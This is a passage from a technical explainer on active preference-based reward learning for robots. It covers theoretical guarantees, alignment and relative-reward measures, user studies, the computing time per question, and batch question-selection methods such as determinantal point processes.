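- It uses the replacement formula, while the proof assumes the logistic one.
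- The search may stop at a local peak instead of the best question.

The sampling error is probably the easiest to accept. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of a volume is at most 0.016, but successive positions of the Metropolis sampler are correlated, so the real error is larger. Golovin and Krause show that if each choice falls short of the best by at most a small fixed amount, the guarantee weakens by at most that amount per question.

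The search leaves a more serious gap in the guarantee. Golovin and Krause allow imperfect choices if each achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible benefit. If the program always found a question at least half as good as the best, it would need twice as many questions for the same guarantee, or about 46 instead of 23 in the example. But a search that stops at a local peak may not reach any fixed fraction of the best score. In the four-candidate example, it can stop at a question that scores 0 when another scores 0.30.

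Even if the program made none of these errors, the guarantee would apply to volume, not to the accuracy of the learned weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues object that because the volume is unnormalised, the result "does not say much about the learning performance". The guarantee is also weak for a method meant to save people's time. Four questions that each split the belief evenly would leave about 6 per cent of its mass, but the guarantee allows 10 per cent to remain after 23 questions.

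How well the program knows each weight depends on the shape of the remaining region as well as its volume. Suppose there are three features, people never make mistakes, and ten questions in a row compare only speed and distance, with the third feature equal in both trajectories. If each question halves the remaining candidates, the ten answers remove 99.9 per cent of the volume. They fix the balance between speed and distance to within a fraction of a degree, yet the third weight could still be strongly positive or strongly negative. The replacement formula makes such a sequence less likely, because once the program knows that balance well, a further question about it is nearly a tie under most samples, and near-ties score poorly. This tendency helps, but the guarantee would hold equally for a program that never asked about the third feature.

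## How few questions the method needs

The guarantee about volume leaves open how many questions a program needs before its weights are good enough to use. Researchers usually track this with alignment, a measure that Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, credit to Sadigh and colleagues. It is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learned ones:

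m = (w_true · ŵ) / (|w_true| |ŵ|)

Here ŵ is the mean of the belief. An alignment of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If the person in the four-candidate example cares only about speed, their true weights are (1, 0), and the estimate has an alignment of 0.71 before the first question and 0.89 after the person answers A. An alignment near 1 can still leave a noticeable angle between the vectors, because the cosine changes slowly there. The angle is 26 degrees at an alignment of 0.9 and 8 degrees at 0.99.

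Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so researchers calculate alignment using simulated people. They draw w_true at random and have a program answer each question according to it.

Papers also calculate alignment differently. Bıyık and Sadigh use the mean of the belief, as above, while *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and colleagues, averages the alignment of 100 samples. Suppose the belief is split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true weights are (0.71, 0.71). The mean points in the same direction as the true weights, so the first method gives 1, but the second gives 0.71 because each sample has an alignment of 0.71. Both papers cite the 2017 paper for the measure, but their numbers are not directly comparable.

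### Similar weights, different behaviour

People judge a robot by its behaviour, which does not change smoothly with the weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give the example of a robot avoiding an obstacle. It takes the same detour over a range of weights, then switches to the other side once the weight on a short path is high enough. Very different weight vectors can therefore produce the same path, and a small change in the weights can produce a different path if it crosses the point where the robot switches sides.

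In another example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, a robot's reward has two features, path length and jerkiness, and the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98. They compared the two estimates by relative reward, which measures how good the robot's chosen path is under the true weights, with 1 as the best possible. For one destination, the first estimate scored 0.98 and the second 0.92. For another, the first scored 0.95 and the second 1.

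They also proved that, at any alignment short of 1, the lost reward can be arbitrarily large. This worst case requires features that can grow without limit. If φ* is the feature vector of the best trajectory and φ′ that of the trajectory the robot chooses, the loss is w·(φ* − φ′). The robot chose its trajectory because it scores at least as well under ŵ, so the loss is at most (w − ŵ)·(φ* − φ′). For weight vectors of length 1 with an alignment of 0.98, this bound is at most 0.2 times the distance between φ* and φ′. Good alignment therefore limits the lost reward when the features are bounded, though the limit may be too loose to be useful.

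Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three robot tasks and found that the correlation between alignment and relative reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. For driving, it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96, depending on the simulated person and the scenario. They used random weights as their estimates instead of learned ones, so these correlations may not hold at the end of a successful learning session. In an earlier driving test by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, estimates with an alignment above about 0.98 led to the best path in every test scenario. Below that level, results varied widely.

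Relative reward is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the scenario, so a good result on one stretch of road may not carry over to another. Wilde, Kulić and Smith found a correlation of 0.92 between errors in the training scenario and errors in new driving scenarios. But Wilde and Alonso-Mora, using the same simulator, compared relative rewards across scenarios and found an average correlation of only 0.48.

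A third measure, held-out log-likelihood, also works with real people. The researcher sets aside some of a person's answers, learns from the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the learned belief gives to the answers set aside. With ten such answers, the score is −6.9 if the belief gives each a probability of 0.5, and −1.1 if it gives each 0.9. Biyik and colleagues report this measure alongside alignment. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) warn that the score has no direct interpretation, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods. It also penalises wrong predictions less when people answer very inconsistently.

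### Designed questions against random ones

In simulated driving, the method of Sadigh et al. (2017) converged on the desired reward faster than approaches that were not active or did not synthesise their questions. These comparisons test whether it helps to choose questions based on earlier answers, and whether it helps to compute new trajectories for those questions.

Bıyık and Sadigh later compared the 2017 method with questions drawn at random from all feasible trajectories. Their first test used an artificial system whose features are simply its controls, so the search can reach any combination of features directly. Simulated people answered the questions, making mistakes according to the logistic formula. Over ten runs, the 2017 method did better than every alternative, including random questions and several ways of choosing questions in batches.

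They then tried five more realistic simulations, with simulated people who never made mistakes. The method did poorly on two of them, the spacecraft landing (Lunar Lander) and the tossing task (Tosser), in which a robot throws an object towards two baskets. Biyik and colleagues found the same weakness in 2024, using 100 random reward functions per task and choosing questions by information gain instead of volume removed. They also attribute it to the search for trajectories. Because the problem appeared with both ways of scoring questions, changing the score alone is unlikely to fix it.

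The table shows the size of the search in the 2024 tests, counting the action values of both trajectories in a question.

| Task | Features | Action values per question | One-at-a-time synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosser | 4 | 8 | Poor |
| Driver | 4 | 20 | No failure reported |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 20 | Poor |
| Swimmer | 3 | 48 | No failure reported |
| Fetch (robot arm) | 4 | 266 | Too slow to include |

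The failures do not increase with the size of the search, which is smallest for Tosser, and may depend more on the shape of the score. In the *Asking Easy Questions* version of Tosser, one feature measures closeness to the nearest basket and falls exponentially with distance. It is almost flat when the object lands far away, and its slope changes abruptly where the nearest basket changes, so following the slope may not improve a throw.

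The advantage of choosing questions actively rather than at random also depends on the measure. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues simulated driving with ten features and let the simulated people answer that two trajectories were about equal. After 20 questions, alignment was 0.77 when the program chose questions for their expected information and 0.64 when it chose them at random. The relative rewards were much closer, at 0.97 and 0.94. Both programs picked from 200 trajectories, each the best for some set of weights, so even the random questions probably compared fairly sensible driving.

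The same researchers compared active and random questions with 18 people, who taught a robot to serve a drink. Participants used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one motion. After ten questions, active selection predicted held-out answers significantly better than random selection. Participants also rated the resulting motion somewhat higher, though that difference was only borderline significant. This supports choosing questions actively, but the program again picked from prepared trajectories instead of synthesising them.

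### What happened with real people

Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study of driving. According to Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, the reward functions learned for different participants were similar. People may largely agree about how a car should drive, or the features may have been too crude to show how they differ. Katz and colleagues attribute the second explanation to the 2017 paper.

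Their own experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions, followed by 75 test questions. Katz and colleagues then added one feature, learned by a neural network, to four hand-made ones. The new reward predicted the test answers better for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. At least some drivers evidently cared about something the original four features did not capture.

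Bıyık and Sadigh recruited ten people with no experience of the simulations, each of whom answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing. They used a batch variant of the method, which scored questions by volume removed but chose ten at a time, before the person had answered any of the ten. About 70 questions were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tossing.

The researchers had no true weights to compare with, so they judged the learned rewards by the behaviour they produced. For driving, they used a single scenario, fixed the car's speed and let the program optimise only the steering, which is an easier test than using the learned reward to control the whole car. Fourteen perfect answers could place each of four weights at one of ten levels, and the 70 driving questions are five times that number. Some of the excess probably comes from human error and some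 from choosing questions in batches, but the study does not show how much.

Most participants had similar driving preferences, as in 2017, perhaps partly because the researchers had told them to aim for safe and efficient driving. Two differed on collisions, and the program was also less certain of their weights. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. This person's answers may reflect how they perceived the collisions more than what they valued. The closeness feature doesn't change abruptly when the cars touch, so no weight on it could separate a dislike of crashes from a tolerance of near misses.

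Preferences for tossing varied more, because people were free to choose either basket. Three participants wanted the nearer one. Others aimed for the farther basket but considered the nearer one better than a miss. A third group preferred even a throw that went too far to one that landed in the nearer basket, since it was at least an attempt at the farther one. The remaining participants also favoured the farther basket but were unsure how to judge objects that fell between the two, and the weights learned for them were much less certain. None of the four features identifies a particular basket, but the program could learn these differences because one feature was the distance thrown.

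More recent studies use far fewer questions per person. *CRED* (2026) used six per task, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used ten. Both gave participants a reward to aim for, which lets researchers compare the learned reward with a known answer. In *CRED*, the task instructions defined the weights, and the median correlation between the learned and assigned rewards was 0.97 for a tabletop task. *Asking Smarter Questions* first showed people three trajectories chosen under the true reward, and each task began with only one underspecified feature. Both problems are easier than learning someone's preferences from scratch, and neither study tests whether the available features can describe people's own preferences.

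### Rewards with more features

Sadigh and colleagues' method can learn from few questions when the reward has a handful of well-chosen features and the search finds good trajectories to compare. Bıyık and Sadigh's realistic tasks used three to six handmade features. Most of the evidence comes from simulated people whose preferences are exactly a weighted sum of those features. The small numbers of questions therefore don't carry over to rewards learned from raw states or images, and Bıyık and Sadigh note that deep reinforcement learning can require more.

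Even with hand-made features, the weights become harder to learn accurately as their number grows. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that some weights affect only a small subset of trajectories. Learning those weights precisely may require questions that hardly improve the robot's behaviour.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith tested a mobile robot with 19 features, 18 for areas of a building a person might want it to use or avoid and one for travel time. They compared two rules for choosing questions, and after ten questions the learned weights were still poor under both. Yet the robot found the best route in nearly all trials after only five questions when it used the rule that compares paths where mistaking one for the other would be a serious error. That result applied to a single start and destination. When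 the researchers changed these, neither the accuracy of the weights nor the quality of the first route predicted how well the robot would do, because the first set of questions had revealed too little about the areas it now had to cross.

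## Where the time goes in computing each question

Asking few questions does not save a person much time if each question takes minutes to compute. Bıyık and Sadigh timed the one-at-a-time method on five simulated tasks in 2018, and it averaged between 79 and 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. In that time, the program draws new samples from the belief, simulates trajectories and searches for a pair that scores well.

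### Sampling, simulation and search

Each run of the Metropolis sampler processes every past answer for each weight vector it proposes, so a run after 70 answers takes ten times as much arithmetic as a run after seven. Even so, with four features and 70 answers, computing the reward gaps for 1,000 proposals takes about 280,000 multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second.

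A full run takes longer than this because it includes an initial period and because a program may keep only one in many positions, since successive ones are so alike. Extra processors don't help much, since each position depends on the one before. Drawing 100 vectors instead of 1,000 would shorten the run but roughly triple the sampling error in every score. Bıyık and Sadigh named the sampler as one reason the one-at-a-time method would stay slow even if the program picked questions from precomputed trajectories.

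Simulation takes time because the program must apply the dynamics f again whenever the search changes an action. The time depends on the number of simulated steps, which can be far larger than the number of actions. In Driver, a driving task that Bıyık and colleagues simulated for *Asking Easy Questions*, the program sets the steering and acceleration five times and holds each setting for 10 steps, so a trajectory has 50 steps. In Tosser, another of their tasks, the object first falls freely for 150 steps. The robot then moves its two joints with two settings, each held for 25 steps, and the simulation runs for another 800 steps so that the person can see where the object goes. A trajectory therefore has 1,000 steps, but the program chooses only four numbers.

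The search multiplies this simulation time. If the simulator cannot supply derivatives, the program has to estimate each slope by changing one action value slightly and simulating again, and it must do this for every new pair the search moves to. Driver needs 22 trajectories per pair, two for the pair itself and one for each of its 20 action values, or 1,100 simulated steps. Tosser has only eight action values per pair, but its ten trajectories take 10,000 steps. A simulator that can calculate derivatives avoids most of the repeated runs. Scoring a pair adds comparatively little time, and that time is about the same for every task.

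Biyik and colleagues published timings in 2024 that allow a rough comparison of these costs. For Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, their program took about 29 seconds to choose a batch of ten questions from trajectories simulated in advance, running the sampler once. Synthesising a single Swimmer question took 146 seconds. If the two timings cover the same steps, simulation and search must account for at least 117 of those seconds, and probably more, because the 29 seconds also include scoring the prepared pairs. For Driver, the same subtraction leaves at least 8 of 36 seconds for simulation and search, so sampling could account for most of the time.

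### The size of the search

The number of values that the program has to choose for each question is

2 × T × dim(u) + dim(x(0))

Here T is the number of times the program sets new actions, dim(u) is the number of controls, and dim(x(0)) is the number of values that describe the starting state. The actions count twice because each question has two trajectories.

In Biyik and colleagues' version of Driver, the car has two controls and T is 5, so the actions require 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 numbers. If the starting state consisted of two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each of two cars, it would add eight, for a total of 28. If the program also chose the second car's actions, as the 2017 method allows, they would add ten more.

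The Fetch robot's arm has seven controls, and T is 19. Its actions therefore take 2 × 19 × 7 = 266 values, plus the starting state. In his thesis, Bıyık fixes the starting state, which leaves 20 values for Driver and 266 for Fetch.

Each extra action value adds one more slope to calculate, but the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of values. If the program tried only ten levels of each value, Tosser's eight values would give 100 million combinations, Driver's 20 would give 10²⁰, and Fetch's 266 would give 10²⁶⁶. Checking every combination is infeasible for Driver or Fetch, so the program can only search for a local peak.

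A search can settle on a poor local peak, which is probably the problem in Lunar Lander and Tosser. The usual precaution is to search from several starting guesses and keep the best result, but each additional guess requires another full search. A program can therefore save time by accepting worse questions, so a short computing time does not by itself show that the search worked well.

Long trajectories make the problem worse. If a program set a car's steering and acceleration ten times a second for 20 seconds, T would be 200 and the two trajectories in a question would require 800 action values. When the program estimates slopes by repeated simulation, doubling the length of a trajectory doubles both the number of simulations and the length of each one, so the computation quadruples.

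Biyik and colleagues shortened the horizons of their tasks (the number of time steps in each trajectory) to keep the search manageable. Holding each action for several steps also reduces the number of values to choose. In the *Asking Easy Questions* version of Driver, each question takes 20 values, compared with 200 if new controls were chosen at all 50 simulated steps.

This simplification makes the robot's movements coarser. A car that sets its controls five times can change its steering only four times after the start. A passenger who dislikes constant small corrections would never see two trajectories that differed in how many the car made, so their answers could not reveal the dislike, even if the designer had included a feature for it.

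In *Asking Easy Questions*, the Fetch arm holds each of its 19 commands for eight steps, but even with this simplification, Bıyık and colleagues found trajectory optimisation prohibitive for their one-at-a-time tests. They also left Fetch out of a comparison in which participants would have judged the behaviour produced by the learned rewards, even though that required searching only for the best single trajectory for each reward, not a pair. For the questions in their user study, they had the arm move directly to a final position instead of following 19 commands.

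### Seconds per question

The table gives the average time to compute one question with the one-at-a-time method. The 2018 tests scored questions by volume removed, and the 2024 tests scored them by information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights.

| Task | Action values per question | Seconds in 2018 | Seconds in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosser | 8 | 149.3 | 46.21 |
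| Driver | 20 | 79.2 | 36.42 |
| Lunar Lander | 20 | 177.4 | 69.42 |
| Mountain Car | 24 | 96.4 | Not tested |
| Swimmer | 48 | 188.9 | 146.32 |
| Fetch | 266 | Not tested | No usable time |

All four tasks tested in both years became faster, by factors ranging from 1.3 for Swimmer to 3.2 for Tosser. The tests used different hardware and scored questions differently, so these speedups are not a reliable measure of progress. A faster computer alone would probably have sped up all the tasks by similar amounts, so the uneven gains suggest that something else changed too.

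The work of calculating the new score, information gain, is unlikely to explain the difference in computing time. Bıyık and colleagues point out that it is of the same order as the work of calculating volume removed. But the choice of score could still affect how long the search runs, because the two scores have different slopes and peaks, and a search that uses one may stop much earlier than a search that uses the other.

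The size of the search does not reliably predict how long it takes. Driver and Lunar Lander have the same number of action values, yet Lunar Lander took about twice as long in both years. Tosser has the fewest values but was still slower than Driver. Its long simulation is a likely reason, if the timed version also ran for 1,000 steps. However, that simulation would make each slope take about nine times as long to compute as in Driver, and Tosser's questions took less than twice as long, so other factors must also affect the time.

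Biyik and colleagues also compared how much different methods learned in the first four minutes. At the average speeds in the table, synthesizing questions one at a time can produce six questions for Driver in that time, but only one for Swimmer.

Palan and colleagues synthesised questions for a Fetch arm in about 45 seconds each, so the method is not always too slow for a robot with many joints. The time depends on how many commands make up a trajectory and how soon the search stops, and both can differ between studies that use the same robot.

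### What the wait means for people

In Bıyık and Sadigh's user study, about 70 questions were enough for sensible driving. At 79.2 seconds each, computing 70 questions would take about 92 minutes, not counting the time people need to watch the trajectories and answer. At the 2024 speed, it would take about 42 minutes.

These figures may be too high, because the study chose its questions in batches, and the one-at-a-time method might need fewer than 70. Tossing would take longer, since about 100 questions at 149.3 seconds each come to more than four hours. At the one-at-a-time speeds of 2018, each participant would have waited nine and a half hours for the full set of 300 questions.

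The time a person takes to answer affects whether designed questions save them any time. If watching a pair of trajectories and choosing one takes 10 seconds, a random question takes 10 seconds and a designed driving question takes about 89 seconds at the 2018 speed, including the wait while it is computed. Designing the questions then saves time only if the person needs to answer fewer than a ninth as many. At the 2024 speed, they would need to answer fewer than about a fifth as many. Some people may still prefer fewer questions because answering takes more concentration than waiting, but a wait of a minute or so is too short to do much else.

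In Palan and colleagues' study with the Fetch arm, computing the 15 comparisons took about 11 minutes per person. Several participants said the wait made the system worse to use, and one wrote, "I wish it was faster to generate the preference [queries]". These people had agreed to take part in an experiment and answered only 15 comparisons, so owners training their own robots with 70 comparisons might be less patient.

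The wait may also help explain why participants did not rate comparisons as easier to use than demonstrations. In response to the complaints, Palan and colleagues began to look at distributed optimisation, which divides a search among several processors. That could speed up each search, but the program still could not start a search until the person had answered the previous question.

While the person is deciding, a program could predict the answer and start searching for the next question. The prediction would be wrong about half the time, because the method picks questions whose answers are hard to predict. The program could instead run two searches, one for each possible answer, and discard the result it doesn't need.

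Even then, the program can hide only as much computing as fits into the time the person takes to answer. If a search takes 79 seconds and the person answers every 10 seconds, the program has to start each search about eight answers in advance. Those eight answers can come in 2⁸, or 256, possible sequences, and the program would need a separate search for each one to be sure of having the right question ready.

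Biyik and colleagues point out that the one-at-a-time method also prevents several people from answering in parallel, which would be useful if they had the same preferences. If ten passengers all want a car to drive the same way, nine of them have nothing to do while one answers the current question. All ten could answer the same question to help correct mistakes, but each repeated answer is less useful than the one before. If the passengers wanted different things, the program could run a separate session for each on its own computer, but every passenger would still wait just as long between questions.

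## Choosing questions from a prepared pool, several at a time

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh shortened the wait by making two changes to the 2017 method. Their program picks its questions from a pool of trajectory pairs simulated beforehand, and it picks ten questions per belief update instead of one. They timed the two changes together, but either could work alone. The pool limits which questions the program can ask, and with batches the program must choose all ten questions before the person answers any of them.

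### A pool in place of the search

To build the pool, the program draws random actions, simulates the resulting trajectories and computes ψ for each pair. Bıyık and Sadigh built one pool of 500,000 pairs for each task and used it for every simulated person and every update. To choose a question, the program draws new weight samples, scores all 500,000 values of ψ and looks for the highest scores.

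The simulator therefore runs before the session starts. The length of the trajectories no longer affects the wait, because the program scores each pair using only ψ, which has one number per feature. With four features, the ψ vectors for the whole pool contain two million numbers and take up about 16 megabytes. Using a prepared pool allowed Biyik and colleagues to include the Fetch arm in their 2024 tests of batch methods, although its 266 action values had made the search too slow to use.

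With a pool, the program also cannot stop at a local peak, as the search can, because it checks every pair. Flat features are less of a problem too, because it does not follow slopes. Biyik and colleagues say this is why their pool-based method avoided the search's failures on Lunar Lander and Tosser.

A pool of 500,000 pairs contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but many possible questions are nearly equivalent. Suppose there are two features, people never make mistakes, and the answers so far have narrowed the weights to a wedge one degree wide. A question is useful only if its boundary passes through the wedge. If the directions of ψ are evenly spread, about one pair in 180 is useful, or about 2,800 pairs in the pool. A large pool is therefore unlikely to run out of useful questions about a few features, as long as its pairs cover the different directions well.

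### Why the ten best questions make a poor batch

The program runs the sampler and scores the pool once per batch of ten questions, which the person then answers in a row. Several people with the same preferences can split the ten questions.

The ideal batch is the one whose ten answers together give the most information about the weights. To calculate the exact value of one batch, the program would have to consider all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. To find the best batch, it would also have to compare about 3 × 10⁵⁰ ways of choosing ten pairs from 500,000. If it first keeps only the 200 highest-scoring pairs, as Biyik and colleagues do, about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible batches remain. Checking them all at a million batches per second would take around 700 years.

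Taking the ten pairs with the highest individual scores is quick, but those pairs are often nearly identical. A small change in ψ barely changes the score, so in a large pool the best question has many close neighbours that score almost as well. Once the person has answered one of them, answers to the others add little information.

The four equally likely candidates from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), illustrate the problem. Suppose the program needs a batch of two questions from a pool of three. Their scores, measured by volume removed, are 0.30 for ψ = (2, −2), 0.26 for (2, −1.8) and 0.16 for (1, −2). The two highest-scoring questions split the candidates into the same two pairs, so if the person never makes mistakes, the second answer adds no information and the batch yields one bit. Replacing (2, −1.8) with (1, −2) raises this to 1.5 bits on average,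 because the new question can also separate (1, 0) from (0.8, 0.6).

Repetition is more useful when people make mistakes. Under the logistic formula, the two similar questions together provide about 0.42 bits and the more varied pair only 0.37. The second answer helps correct an error in the first, and (1, −2) is a weaker question on its own. Variety therefore matters most when people answer consistently, as the simulated people in most of these tests did.

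### Clusters and elimination

Bıyık and Sadigh tested four quick ways to fill a batch. The simplest, greedy selection, takes the ten highest-scoring questions, even if they are similar. The other three start with the 200 highest-scoring questions, so that every question is reasonably informative, then choose ten that differ from one another. They measure the difference between two questions by the straight-line distance between their ψ vectors.

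Medoid selection divides the 200 questions into ten clusters of similar questions and takes the medoid of each, which is the question with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. It does not use the cluster's average ψ because that average may not correspond to any pair of trajectories. The method ignores the scores after using them to choose the 200 questions, so it can discard the highest-scoring question.

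Boundary medoid selection spreads the questions further apart. It keeps only the points on the outer boundary of the 200 (in two dimensions, those that a rubber band stretched around the whole set would touch), then clusters them and takes the medoids. Bıyık and colleagues warn in *APReL* that it is not always possible to find this boundary efficiently.

Successive elimination uses the scores throughout. The program finds the two questions that are closest together, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain, which takes 190 removals. In the example with three questions, (2, −2) and (2, −1.8) are closest, so the program removes (2, −1.8) and keeps the more varied pair. The highest-scoring question always survives because the program removes a question only when the other one scores higher.

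### Measuring variety with a determinant

Successive elimination compares only the two closest questions at each step. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to evaluate the batch as a whole in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets whose members differ. The program searches for the mode of this distribution, which is the most probable batch, rather than drawing a batch at random.

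The calculation starts with the similarity between each two questions i and j:

S_ij = exp(−|ψ_i − ψ_j|² / (2σ²))

The similarity is 1 for identical questions and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. The program then combines similarity with the scores q_i and q_j in a table called the kernel:

L_ij = q_i^γ S_ij q_j^γ

The exponent γ controls how much the scores count relative to variety. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the kernel that belongs to its questions. For a batch of two, this is

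L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂L₂₁ = (q₁q₂)^(2γ) (1 − S₁₂²)

The first factor grows with the scores of the two questions, and the second shrinks to zero as the questions become identical. Geometrically, each question corresponds to an arrow whose length depends on its score, and the arrows of similar questions point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the area that two arrows span, or of the volume that three or more span. The area grows as the arrows get longer or closer to perpendicular, and it is zero when they point in the same direction.

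The table applies the formula to the three questions in the example, with γ = 1 and σ = 1, and adds a fourth question, (−2, 2). The program has already chosen (2, −2) and needs a second question.

| Second question | Score | Distance from (2, −2) | Similarity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1.8) | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.00024 |
| (1, −2) | 0.16 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.0015 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.30 | 5.7 | 0.00 | 0.0081 |

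Of the first two options, (1, −2) has a determinant about six times as large, despite its lower score. The balance depends on γ, and with γ = 4 the near-duplicate's determinant would be three times that of (1, −2).

The last row shows a weakness in the distance. The question (−2, 2) is (2, −2) with trajectories A and B swapped, so it reveals nothing new about a person who answers consistently. Yet the formula treats the two as almost completely different and gives this batch the highest determinant. Medoid selection and successive elimination use the same distance, so they can also select both versions of a question. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, avoid this by comparing two pairs in both orders and using the smaller distance.

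Finding the mode exactly is NP-hard, so the program builds the batch one question at a time. It starts with the highest-scoring question, then repeatedly adds the one that gives the largest determinant. Choosing ten questions from 200 this way requires computing about 2,000 determinants instead of 2.25 × 10¹⁶. In theory, the resulting batch can have a much smaller determinant than the mode. Bıyık and colleagues also developed a slower method with a better guarantee. In tests with 200 random points, it matched or beat the one-at-a-time method in 93 per cent of runs for batches of three and 97 per cent for batches of 20. They still used the faster method in their main experiments because batching is meant to save time.

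### How the batch methods compare

Biyik and colleagues compared the batch methods on five tasks, using 100 random reward functions for each. The simulated people made no mistakes and answered 60 questions, or 90 for Lunar Lander, which has more features. The ranking reflects alignment over the whole session, so both early learning and high final alignment improved a method's rank.

| Overall rank | Method | How it chooses ten questions |
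|---|---|---|
| 1 | Determinantal point process | Adds the question that gives the largest determinant |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Removes the lower scorer of the closest two |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | Searches whole batches at random, within a time limit |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | Takes one question per cluster on the outer boundary |
| 5 | Medoids | Takes one question per cluster |
| 6 | Greedy selection | Takes the highest scorers |

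The determinantal method did significantly better than all the others on every task except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination came first. Simulated annealing, the only method that tried to maximise the joint information from all ten answers, came third. This may be due more to the time limit than to that goal, because Biyik and colleagues stopped it once it had run as long as the slowest of the other methods.

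The ranking held under two ways of scoring questions. The 2024 tests used information gain, while Bıyık and colleagues used volume removed in 2019, with smaller pools of 100,000 pairs. In the 2019 tests, the determinantal method was significantly ahead of the four simpler methods after 30 questions on all four tasks, except that it tied with successive elimination on an artificial linear system. The team chose γ separately for each task, using another 100 random reward functions. The best values ranged from 0 for driving to 4 for the Fetch arm, but γ had only a slight effect. At γ = 0 the scores only determine which 200 questions pass the first cut, so in driving it was enough to choose varied questions from those 200.

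In 2018, all the batch methods took 3.8 to 5.7 seconds per question, compared with 79 to 189 seconds for the one-at-a-time search. In 2024, they took about 2.9 to 3.7 seconds. On each task, the slowest method took less than half a second longer than the fastest, so the better methods added almost no computation time.

These figures are averages over a batch. The person waits about half a minute and then answers ten questions without interruption. For the 70 driving questions in Bıyık and Sadigh's user study, seven such waits would total less than four minutes, compared with about 42 minutes at the one-at-a-time speed of 2024. If an answer takes 10 seconds, a question from a batch takes about 13 seconds, including its share of the wait. Choosing batches is then faster than asking random questions if it reduces the number of questions by about a quarter, whereas the one-at-a-time search would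 have to reduce it by four-fifths.

### What a batch costs in extra questions

Batch methods are faster, but they choose the later questions in a batch without using the answers to the earlier ones. On Bıyık and Sadigh's artificial linear system, every batch method learned less per question than the one-at-a-time method, though more than choosing questions at random. Successive elimination did best on average among the batch methods, but with only ten runs its lead over boundary medoids was not statistically clear.

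That test does not isolate the effect of batching, because the one-at-a-time method searched all possible questions while the batch methods chose from a pool. Varying the batch size gives cleaner evidence. Bıyık and Sadigh did this on the linear system, and Biyik and colleagues repeated it for driving with 100 random reward functions. Larger batches took less time per question but needed more questions to reach the same accuracy.

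The theoretical guarantee weakens much more than these results suggest. For batches of ten, the guarantee requires ten times as many questions, so the 23 questions in the earlier example become 230. Bıyık and Sadigh's proof pessimistically assumes that only the best question in each batch removes any volume. It applies to greedy selection and successive elimination because they always keep that question. Bıyık and colleagues extended it to the determinantal method, which also keeps the best question. The proof does not cover the medoid methods, which may discard it.

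Bıyık and Sadigh began with ten random questions, although the first answers are usually the most informative. They suggest starting with small batches and making them larger during the session, so that the program could use the early answers sooner. The early updates also require the least computation from the sampler.

### Which change saves the time?

The published comparison favours the batch methods over the one-at-a-time method because only they had a pool. Biyik and colleagues concede that this could bias the timings, but argue that a batch method would still be faster because it scores the pool and runs the sampler only once for every ten questions.

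From their figures, we can roughly estimate how much time the pool would save without batching. Greedy selection scores the pool and takes the top ten questions. Taking only the top one would require the same sampling and scoring, so it should take about as long as choosing a whole batch. The middle column of the table is therefore the time of the fastest batch method multiplied by ten.

| Task | Search, one at a time | Pool, one at a time (estimate) | Pool, ten at a time |
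|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 36 s | 29 s | 2.9 s |
| Tosser | 46 s | 29 s | 2.9 s |
| Lunar Lander | 69 s | 30 s | 3.0 s |
| Swimmer | 146 s | 29 s | 2.9 s |
| Fetch | No usable time | 33 s | 3.3 s |

For driving, nearly all of the improvement comes from spreading one wait over ten questions, and little comes from the pool. For Swimmer, the pool alone would generate questions about five times faster, and for Fetch, the method is unusable without it. The pool helps most when simulation and search are slow, and batching divides the remaining time per question by ten.

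Biyik and colleagues expect that a method that chooses one question at a time from a pool would learn more per question than their determinantal method, but they did not test it because scoring every pair for each question "is too slow". With 500,000 pairs, 1,000 weight samples and two possible answers, one question requires 10⁹ evaluations of an answer's probability. Each evaluation is short, however. With four features, computing the reward gaps takes about two billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds. The program can also divide the pairs among several processors, because it scores each pair independently. Sampling may therefore take up more of the half-minute than scoring does.

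Some of the same researchers had used a pool this way before. For the main simulations in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık and colleagues sped up the process by choosing each question from 500,000 random pairs. They used 100 weight samples instead of 1,000, which reduces the work to 10⁸ evaluations. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* also describes scoring every possible question in a prepared dataset at each step. Scoring a whole pool for each question is slower than batching, but it is practical for research and avoids the loss from choosing questions before earlier ones are answered.

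Using fewer samples makes each score less accurate. When the program takes the highest of 500,000 such scores, it tends to pick a pair that happens to divide those particular samples well. A direct test would use the same pool and number of samples for both methods, and measure both the time people spend answering and the computing time.

### What a random pool leaves out

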